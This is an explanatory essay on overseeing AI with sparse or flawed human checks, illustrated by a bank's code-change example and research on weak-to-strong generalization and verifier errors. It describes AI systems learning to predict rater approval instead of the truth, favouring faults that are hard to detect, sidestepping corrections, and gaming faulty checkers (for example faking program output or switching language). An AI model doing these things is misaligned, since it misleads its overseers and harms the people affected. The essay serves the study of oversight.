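| Catch rate for this fault (*s*) | Chance of catching it at least once in 500 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | about 750 |
| 5% | 12% | about 12,000 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The bank can raise *f* by choosing more carefully what to check, and *s* by finding a better rater or better equipping the current one. But because *f* and *s* are multiplied together, no method of choosing what to check helps with a fault that the rater never recognizes.

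The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. But a catch rate of 5% might mean that one of the bank's twenty engineers knows about the fault and always catches it, while the others never do. If the bank gave all 500 checks to one engineer picked at random, its chance of catching the fault would be only about 4.6%. Rotating the checks among all twenty would raise that to the full 12%.

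### Random checks and rare faults

Uniform random sampling can pick any kind of change, but it seldom picks the rare ones. If one change in 10,000 alters how the bank handles a customer's death, the AI makes such a change about every ten days. If the engineer checks one change in 1,000, they will see one of these about once in 40 years of work.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe the same difficulty at a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If a model classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages correctly, only about one page in 20,000 is a hateful page that the model missed. Someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the model had wrongly flagged, which together would matter far less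 to an advertiser than the one missed page.

### Asking where the predictor is unsure

The usual way to save labeling effort is *uncertainty sampling*, which sends people the cases the model is least sure about. At the bank, the engineer would check changes with an estimated chance of approval near 50%. If the estimates are accurate, her decision on one of these changes is much harder to predict than her decision on a change at 97%, so it can provide more information.

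*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty estimates to choose which answers to compare when collecting preferences for training language models. It matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. Its two new methods favored pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, rather than just the least certain cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a simpler division of work during training, in which a reward model that takes little compute scores the answers where its uncertainty is low and a stronger model judges the rest.

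Uncertainty sampling sends only the doubtful cases to a better judge and leaves the confident ones unchecked. This is reasonable when confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but it fails for a *confidently wrong extrapolation*, a bad action unlike those in the training data that the predictor approves with little doubt. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color separated the two perfectly, so the model confidently labels a white dog a cat. Uncertainty sampling would skip the white dog, just as it would skip the resend change at 97%. In the formula, it pushes *f* toward zero for the faults the predictor is most confident are absent.

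Even the savings from uncertainty sampling are inconsistent. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on AI judges' preferences between pairs of answers. It compared random pairs with pairs selected by a method that first looks for prompts where the model is uncertain. The selected pairs gave no consistent advantage, and selecting them made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. The method did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs with random pairs. The experiments measured how good the trained models were, not how many confident mistakes each method found, so they mainly weaken the case for using uncertainty sampling to save money.

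The bank could also train several predictors and check the changes on which they disagree. This exposes mistakes that only some of them make, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that it cannot expose a mistake they all share. Each predictor's score is the true quality of the change plus an error. If five predictors all give a change 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 2 and all five may be overrating it by 7. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases.

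The bank therefore needs evidence from outside the group, but that evidence can also be wrong. If all five predictors approve a sound change and the engineer wrongly rejects it, the result looks the same as if the five shared an error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside sources can solve this problem if their errors are independent, and suggest sources that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge. At the bank, a replay of recorded transfers and the engineer's opinion might qualify.

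### Searching for confident mistakes

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that checks help most where a wrong label would do the most damage. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems without showing them most of the true answers. A model solved each problem several times, and the training treated its most common answer as correct. This works for a while, but then the wrong answers reinforce themselves and performance collapses. The researchers supplied true answers for 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing which ones. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

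| Problems that received true answers | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion | 8-billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% with the most misleading labels | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing the problems on which the model's answers varied most was little or no better than choosing at random. This method misses errors that the model repeats every time, because those answers don't vary. Targeting the most misleading labels helped the two larger models, but the researchers could identify those labels only because they already had every true answer.

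Their practical method trains a small classifier on the true answers collected so far to predict where more of them would help most. It also leaves doubtful labels out of the training. With the same 20% budget, the largest model reached 43.6, close to the result with all the true answers. The bank could copy this method. But if it trained the classifier on the engineer's verdicts instead of true answers, the classifier would learn to find changes that she would reject and the predictor would not. It would not learn to find changes that both misjudge.

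People can also search for errors. Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers up to 50 cents for each web page they found that a classifier had mislabeled, and paid more when the classifier had been more confident. In the first designs, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then created separate tasks for wrongly flagged pages and missed hate speech, and had trusted judges settle each claim before the bonus became final.

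In the final design, 27% of the pages players submitted for the hate speech classifier were real errors, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels. Such a sample contains more errors than a plain random sample. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors the players found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence.

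The pages the players found also formed patterns. A model trained on some of them classified the others well, so the original classifiers were probably missing whole types of page, not just a few odd ones. The same model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, which mostly came from borderline pages. The bank would need both methods to find the two kinds of mistake.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their program groups similar cases that received similar confidence scores and checks one from each group. It then checks more cases from the groups where errors turn up, while still checking the others occasionally. In the experiment with cats and dogs, it focused on white and brown dogs and soon rarely checked white cats. It did better than picking cases at random, picking the least certain ones, or picking those least like the training data.

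The test suited the method, though. In most of the datasets, the researchers had created the model's blind spots by removing whole groups of examples from its training data, so the errors were bound to cluster, as the method assumes. If errors were scattered thinly over unrelated changes, such a search would have no pattern to follow.

An AI can search even faster than paid workers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) looked for bad answers that a reward model scores highly. They trained a language model on reversed human preferences so that it would write answers people dislike, and steered its choice of words toward whatever the reward model scored well. Adding these answers, correctly labeled, to the training data made the reward model more robust on average. But people's preferences determined which answers were labeled bad, so at the bank this search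 would find prediction errors and still treat the resend change as good.

In the other experiments, the searchers could count on someone to recognize an error. Anyone can see that a white dog is a dog, and trained judges can usually recognize hate speech. But if a worker submitted the resend change to the bank as a mistake, the engineer would rule that it wasn't one and refuse the bonus.

A search also can't measure how common an error is, because searchers look where errors are likely. If a quarter of the changes they submit are bad, the bank still knows almost nothing about the other changes. It should therefore keep some of its checks random, to estimate how often the engineer would object, and use the rest to search.

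### Paying a second learner to object

Christiano combined random selection with a search in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*. The scheme has two learners. A proposes actions and B can challenge them. For each action, the system goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. With a probability of 99%, the system takes the action and moves on.
2. Otherwise, the system asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B earns 0.
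3. If B does, the system calls in the human operator.
4. The operator can start more AI agents of the same design to help her find and weigh faults in the proposal. These helpers are more cautious, because B gets an opportunity to challenge every one of their actions.
5. The operator gives A +1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it doesn't. She gives B +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
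6. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

Unlike a check in the counterfactual loop, a challenge stops the action, and it also saves the operator's time. At the bank, B would look at about ten changes a day. Suppose B is as good as the critic in the earlier example, which objected to half of the bad changes and a tenth of the good ones. If 2.4% of the changes are bad, B raises about one challenge a day, and 11% of its challenges are to bad changes. The engineer still reviews one change a day, but that change is more than four times as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

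The payoffs would discourage this B, however. If the engineer upholds a challenge with probability *p*, B's expected payoff is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only when *p* is above one half. Even if the engineer judges perfectly, she upholds only 11% of B's challenges, so B loses 0.78 points per challenge on average and learns to challenge only the clearest cases. The bank could correct this by giving B about 8 points for a successful challenge and still deducting 1 for a failed one.

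No reward fixes the harder problem, which is that *p* is the chance that the engineer agrees with B, not that B is right. If B challenges the resend change and she can't see what is wrong with it, she sides with A and B loses a point. After enough such losses, B stops raising the issue, even if everything in its training data indicates that customers will pay twice. B then becomes a second predictor of the engineer's opinion, and the bank may take its silence as a sign that the change is sound.

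The challenger helps if the engineer can settle the dispute. Suppose B also tells her which transfer to replay. She replays it, sees the second payment and upholds the challenge, although she still knows nothing about other banks' systems. B has shown her a fault she would not have found, and has an incentive to show her more. Similarly, whether a debate between models helps depends on whether its judge can settle the dispute.

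Christiano recognizes this dependence. Three of his hopes for the scheme are that the operator, with her helpers, can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are, that AI systems can explain their actions nearly as well as they choose them, and that A cannot learn to make bad proposals that survive all criticism. The helpers can't supply the missing judgment because, according to Arbital, all their direction must ultimately come from the operator's choices, with no outside source of feedback. Christiano had also planned to pass the learners' output through a weaker filtering program first, but he dropped the idea because the learners might find ways to communicate with the filter.

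### A rare hint and a large penalty

A rater who can't see a fault on her own might see it if someone told her where to look. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes giving the overseer a random piece of advice at each check. His example is an AI that writes essays using a library so large that the overseer can read only a few of its books. The overseer can't rule out plagiarism, but she can compare the essay with a few books picked at random. If the AI has copied, there is a small chance that she has picked the books it copied from.

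The bank could write 1,000 short notes on ways that payment systems fail and hand the engineer one at random with each check. One note explains that some banks do not recognize repeated messages. She rejects the resend change if she gets that note and approves it otherwise, so her catch rate rises from zero to 0.1%. That is almost useless for finding the fault, because if the fault appears in 0.5% of the checked changes, 500 checks have a 0.25% chance of catching it.

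Saunders wants to deter the AI, not to find its mistakes. Following a principle that Jeremy Bentham stated in 1789, he makes the punishment larger as it becomes less certain. Suppose a bad change earns the AI 1 point if nobody objects and costs it *L* points if the engineer catches it, which happens with probability *p* at a check. The expected reward at a check is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *L*

which is negative when *L* is larger than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With *p* at 0.1%, any penalty above 999 points makes the change a bad bet.

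This requires that the set of notes always includes one that exposes the fault. The bank can include a note about repeated messages only if somebody there has thought of the problem, and then it might do better to test every resend change directly. Saunders suggests more general sets, such as random locations in the AI's memory or all texts up to some length. But he warns that the set of all texts would include strange ones, perhaps some that convince the overseer that every safe action is forbidden. With penalties this large, even rare false alarms matter. If the engineer wrongly objects to one good change in 10,000 and the penalty is 999, the AI loses a tenth of its reward for good work.

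The AI must also know that the change is bad and understand the penalty. An AI that knows customers will pay twice has a reason not to propose the resend change. An AI that wrongly believes all banks drop repeated messages expects no penalty, so it proposes the change. The method therefore works much better against deception than against honest mistakes.

An AI that is merely unsure may respond in a worse way, by preferring changes whose faults would be hard to find. With a fixed penalty of 1,000 points, it loses 10 points on average for a fault that ten of the notes would expose, but only 1 point for a fault that a single note would expose. In Saunders's example, an AI that fears copying by accident writes about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer books could reveal the copying.

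Saunders proposes dividing the penalty by the chance of detecting the particular fault. The penalties become 100 and 1,000 points, so the average penalty for each fault is 1 point. But the bank would have to know how many of its notes expose a fault, which Saunders admits is unrealistic. He suggests using a low estimate of the chance of detection, which removes only part of the incentive to hide.

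### Planting known errors

To use the detection formula, the bank needs the engineer's catch rate, which it can't work out from her ordinary verdicts. To measure it, the bank's testers write changes with known faults and mix them in with the changes she checks, but never let the faulty ones go live. Her catch rate is the share of these faulty changes that she rejects. The testers also include changes they have established to be sound, so that they can measure her false alarm rate.

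The bank should use only planted faults that the predictor approves, since those are the ones that would reach customers. If the predictor already blocks wrongly rounded fees, the engineer's skill at spotting them doesn't measure what her checks add. She should also record her verdict before she sees the predictor's estimate, because people tend to defer to automated judgments (automation bias).

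If one check in five contains a planted fault, the bank collects about 50 results a year. For a catch rate near one half, the margin of error is then about 14 percentage points either way. Fifty results are enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 5%, but too few to measure the catch rate for each kind of fault separately.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied people supervising an AI that scored teaching videos, and planted errors in its scores. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos on ten criteria without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and marked how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

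The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. These rates give a likelihood ratio of 4.4 (44% / 10%), so an objection from one of these experts would raise the chance that a score is wrong from, say, 5% to 19%. That is enough to justify checking the score again, but not overruling the AI. The experts seem to have treated their objections the same way, since they seldom changed their own ratings, even after disagreeing with a planted score. The 44% comes from the second round, after the experts had seen the AI's reasons, and might have been different if they hadn't seen them.

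The experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A bank could therefore get almost any catch rate it liked by choosing how obvious to make the planted faults. If the engineer caught 80% of the planted faults but only 5% of the real ones, the bank would think that 500 checks had an 87% chance of exposing a real fault when the true chance was 12%.

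The same study includes a video with a real error. It places the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The AI noticed this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The researchers had deliberately excluded planted errors that experts could recognize only with knowledge from outside the video. This was reasonable, because they wanted errors that everyone could verify, but it means that the 44% doesn't cover mistakes like this one. Of the 34 scores they had altered, they discarded 8 as invalid test cases.

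The bank's testers would probably make a similar choice without meaning to. They know the bank's systems, so they would plant faults in the bank's code and wouldn't think to plant one that depends on how another bank treats repeated messages. Past failures make more realistic test cases, particularly mistakes by earlier versions of the same AI. But the bank knows only about the failures that somebody noticed, which are likely to be the ones that are easier to detect. The bank could also hire someone from another bank to write faults, since that person would know things that neither the engineer nor the testers do.

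Planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones, so the bank learns more from a miss than from a catch. If the engineer misses all 30 planted faults of one kind, the bank can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that her catch rate for that kind is below 10%, and she is unlikely to do better on subtler versions. If she catches all 30, the bank has learned only that she can find the faults its testers thought of.

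## What the AI learns from a rare correction

In the best case, a random check selects the change that resends unanswered transfers, and the engineer replays a month of recorded payments, sees customers paying twice and rejects the change. Only one change in a thousand is checked, so the bank cares most about how the AI now treats the other 999. Her rejection could teach the AI to avoid changes that make customers pay twice, or only to avoid changes where this engineer, using this replay tool, would notice the second payment.

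### Two policies that pass the same checks

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano imagines training an AI to make money for its owner and to answer questions about the world, where the training questions are only ones that people can answer reliably. He hopes the AI will follow the *intended policy*, which is to answer honestly to the best of its ability. For example, if it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it would mention the merger when asked. But it might instead follow the *instrumental policy*, which is to give whatever answer scores well in training, for example by predicting what a person would say. Both policies do well on the training questions, but they can differ on questions that people can't answer by themselves.

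At the bank, an AI with the intended policy rejects bad changes, and an AI with the instrumental policy rejects changes that the engineer would reject. Suppose the engineer's replay tool uses records from a month without a bank holiday, and the AI considers a change that moves standing orders due on a holiday to the last working day before it. Another part of the software, which the AI has read and the engineer hasn't, already sends those orders on the first working day after the holiday, so the change would make tenants pay their rent twice.

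| Change | Customers pay twice | Replay shows it | Intended policy | Instrumental policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend unanswered transfers | Yes | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| Round a fee down, as the price list says | No | No | Approve | Approve |
| Pay standing orders before a holiday | Yes | No | Reject | Approve |

The two policies differ only where the engineer is wrong, so checking the resend change can't distinguish them, however carefully she does it. They do differ on the holiday change, but when she checks it, she replays the month, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Training then treats the intended policy's correct rejection of the change as a mistake.

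The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrate the same split with a diamond on a pedestal. Two situations produce identical observations, but in one the diamond is gone. When asked whether the diamond is still there, an AI that simulates a human answers "yes" both times, while an AI that reports what it knows answers "yes" when the diamond is there and "no" when it is gone. One suggestion is to reward AIs whose answers vary more, but an AI could also earn that reward by varying its answers for irrelevant reasons, such as the result of a coin toss.

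More checks of the same kind make the problem worse. Suppose 500 checks include 12 false approvals, and suppose training favors the shortest full description of the answers. A description based on the truth has to list the 12 exceptions, which takes

log₂ C(500, 12) ≈ 79 bits

where C(500, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 answers out of 500. A description based on the engineer's habits needs no such list if those habits explain her mistakes. The intended policy therefore wins only if it is at least 79 bits simpler. After 5,000 checks with 120 false approvals, it has to be about 810 bits simpler. Christiano, too, expects even a small advantage for the instrumental policy to prevail if trainers keep collecting flawed answers.

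He is also concerned because an AI that already predicts people for its work can reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas honest answers may require it to learn to translate its own knowledge into human terms. He reports that many optimists expect sufficiently smart models to answer honestly anyway, but he has mostly avoided this way of training because he fears the instrumental policy. In his counterfactual loop, the designers ask the predictor for the rater's answer, so that policy isn't a malfunction.

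### Learning only a patch

An AI can also learn too little from a correction. After the engineer rejects the resend change, the AI may learn only that she objects to resending after thirty seconds, and propose resending after forty-five. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. If people forbid one way to reach a high score, the AI takes the closest way they haven't forbidden. If the AI proposes one such variant each working day, the bank's random checks will reach one about every 1,000 working days, or four years.

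Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners patch it with a rule against breaking white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. Armstrong proposed that the AI should learn from the pattern of the patches. It might get rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying a drunk owner. He hoped it could infer from enough rules like these that it shouldn't imprison small children, even though no rule covers that.

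If the engineer has rejected double payments, double fees and duplicate refunds, the AI might infer that no instruction should take effect twice. It would then reject the holiday change that she can't judge, which would help the bank. But the same rejections fit the rule "avoid whatever the engineer would catch". A critic told Armstrong that, by default, we should expect an AI to learn that an action is legitimate exactly when a person would label it legitimate.

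Armstrong then suggested telling the AI how familiar each situation is to people. In familiar situations, it would treat their verdicts as accurate. In less familiar ones, it would get examples of verdicts that people had reversed after careful thought. It would then extend the pattern to unfamiliar situations, where even careful thought doesn't expose the mistakes. Because the AI would assume from the start that people are sometimes wrong there, it shouldn't simply learn to predict approval.

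The critic's main objection was that this requires a good *prior*, meaning that before the AI sees any examples, it already has good assumptions about which judgments are likely to be correct. Suppose the engineer reverses ten hasty approvals after a replay. One AI might conclude that she overlooks repeated instructions, and another that she overlooks whatever a replay reveals. Both conclusions fit all ten reversals, but only the first leads the AI to reject the holiday change. Armstrong himself did not expect the suggestion to work as stated.

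### Careful verdicts among hasty ones

The bank may have many hasty verdicts and only a few careful ones. Suppose the engineer approves every change like the resend one after a 30-second look, but rejects 90% of them after a replay. If one verdict in a hundred is careful and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, the predictor's best estimate of approval is

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 10% = 99.1%

The careful verdicts have almost no effect. The bank could give them more weight in training, but each would have to count about 124 times as much as a hasty one for rejections to outweigh approvals.

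A simpler method is to record how the engineer reached each verdict and give that to the predictor as an input. The predictor can then learn that she approves 100% of these changes after a quick look and 10% after a replay. For a change that nobody has checked, the AI sets the input to "replay" and acts on the resulting estimate. The hasty verdicts still help the predictor learn her preferences in general, and the careful ones show where a replay changes her mind.

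The engineer should flip a coin to choose which changes to replay. If she replays only the changes that look suspicious to her, the predictor gets no careful verdicts on tidy-looking ones like the resend change, and its predictions of what she would say after replaying them are guesses.

Marking the verdicts lets the AI follow the rater's careful judgment instead of her hasty one, but it doesn't ensure that the AI learns the truth. She would approve the holiday change even after a replay. Christiano once proposed something similar, in which a more elaborate way of answering questions uses extra evidence and help from AI to catch the mistakes of a simple one. An AI that predicted only the simple answers would no longer fit the data, but an AI might learn to predict the elaborate answers, including their mistakes. He hoped this would be harder to learn than honesty, because an AI can't easily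 simulate helpers as complex as itself.

### Students that outdo their teachers

In experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization*, a strong model, the student, learns from the answers of a weaker one, the teacher, and often ends up better than the teacher. These results contradict a conclusion readers might draw from the argument so far, that an AI trained on a rater's verdicts can at best match the rater.

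Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this test at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. They measured success as the share of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on true answers that a student trained on the teacher's answers recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on true answers − teacher)

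In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet and the model trained on true labels, or about 42%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results were mixed on chess puzzles, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. This task is the closest to the bank's predictor. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's. On the language tasks, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about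 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and smallest teacher.

Later work came closer to the results of training on true answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a small set of true answers to train a classifier that estimates whether a teacher's answer is right from the teacher's internal activity. They then trained students only on the answers the classifier rated most likely to be right. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

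| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Random teacher answers | Trusted teacher answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

For five of the eight students, training on trusted answers gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on true ones, and for one it gave better results. The classifier had learned from true answers to a different test with the same format. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

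The students in the table were far better than their teachers before any training, and even training on true answers improved them by only about 7 to 9 points. The teachers probably helped them use knowledge they already had. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which studied 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, suggests that teachers also add knowledge that students lack. In its example, a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, if each knows things that the other doesn't.

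*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used AI agents to look for better training methods. The task was to use a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see how much of the gap each recovered. Those scores were calculated from true answers, so true answers guided the choice of method even though the students learned only from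 weak labels.

These results weaken the thesis. The bank's AI may have read that many banks don't recognize repeated messages. From the engineer's verdicts on simpler changes, it could learn that she wants customers to pay only once, and then reject the resend change even though she would approve it. A rater who can't judge an action can therefore still help the AI judge it correctly by showing what people want on easier actions, but the AI has to supply the knowledge that corrects the mistake.

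### Which mistakes the student copies

Most explanations for why students outdo their teachers assume the student has some advantage, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). The student may have more capacity, its training may penalize complicated solutions more heavily, or researchers may stop training before it has absorbed the teacher's mistakes.

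Stopping early matters because the student is trained to copy its teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits those labels would imitate them perfectly and recover none of the gap. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires true answers. The predictor in the counterfactual loop keeps learning from the engineer for as long as the bank uses it, so it may lose whatever independence it had at first.

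*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality that links the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the remaining difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels, and ε is an error term. If the student matches its labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. The inequality also depends on assumptions, often including that the student can represent the truth, so disagreeing with the labels is not enough to make a student better.

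The kind of mistake matters too. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze a simplified student that can represent some patterns and not others. It copies the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. If the student would still have some error after training on true answers, called its floor, then

teacher's error = copied part + filtered part

student's error = floor + copied part

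so the student improves on its teacher only if the filtered part is larger than the floor. In one of their examples, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. A floor of 2 with a copied part of 1 or 4 would give these figures.

When an engineer rejects a good change because her inbox is full, the AI can't predict her mistake from the change, so this kind of error tends to average out. Systematic errors are harder to deal with because the AI can copy a simple pattern, such as never considering what the receiving bank does. In synthetic experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's mistakes were harder to imitate. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar limit in another simplified setting, where the student reduces some of the teacher's error but the teacher's blind spots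 still limit its performance.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human raters. Future models will probably understand human behavior well, which could make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. More checks by the same engineer can't show whether the bank's AI has copied her mistakes. Li and Cai prove that, without true answers, the same data can fit both a case where a student improves on its teacher and a case where it does worse. They also show that a limited number of true answers can settle which case holds, because only certain features of the truth matter for telling them apart.

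### Rewards that pay for mistakes

An AI rewarded for its own actions can learn to take the actions that a rater wrongly approves, rather than just copy the rater's mistakes. Researchers study this in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where an automatic checker rewards a model's answers.

Random errors mostly slow this training. If an approved answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the average score of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. With rates of 80% and 50%, the difference is only 0.3, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

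In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and tracked how often each model's answers were actually correct.

Wrong rejections mainly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed them. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

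Wrong approvals could do lasting damage. When the checker approved any answer that was close enough, both models learned to get close and then stopped improving. When it approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", they also stopped improving before reaching their potential, although they mostly kept reasoning correctly. When it approved any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and make up its output.

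The initial rate of wrong approvals didn't predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues had the checker approve near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, especially for the OLMo model, probably because the rewards now pushed the answers in one direction. Similarly, to predict how much harm the engineer's false approvals will do in training, the bank has to know which habits they reward as well as how often they occur.

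Ordinary checkers make such mistakes too, although models don't always learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained to write code using tests that were sometimes too lenient. About 9% of the rewarded attempts passed the lenient tests but failed stricter ones, and an audit confirmed that roughly half of these contained wrong code. Training rewarded this code but apparently didn't teach the models to produce it.

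Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record can't reveal mistakes the checker accepts. Relabeling some of the accepted answers from right to wrong would not change any reward or training step. The researchers tested a remedy on a model that had to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right only for those two. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers were accepted and 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers against the true answers, and training also pushed the model away from the mistakes the audits found, 95.2% of its answers were correct.

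Egashira and colleagues tested rarer correction by replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten overcame most of the stalling. The training compares several attempts at the same problem, so once the faulty checker approves all of them, its approvals no longer favor any attempt, and what the model learns depends on the perfect checker. In the case that had led to collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, but one step in two prevented it. Most models kept the habits that had earned the wrong approvals, but learned to combine them with correct reasoning. The bank checks one change in a thousand, so even perfectly accurate checks might not be enough if all the AI's other feedback rewards a harmful habit.
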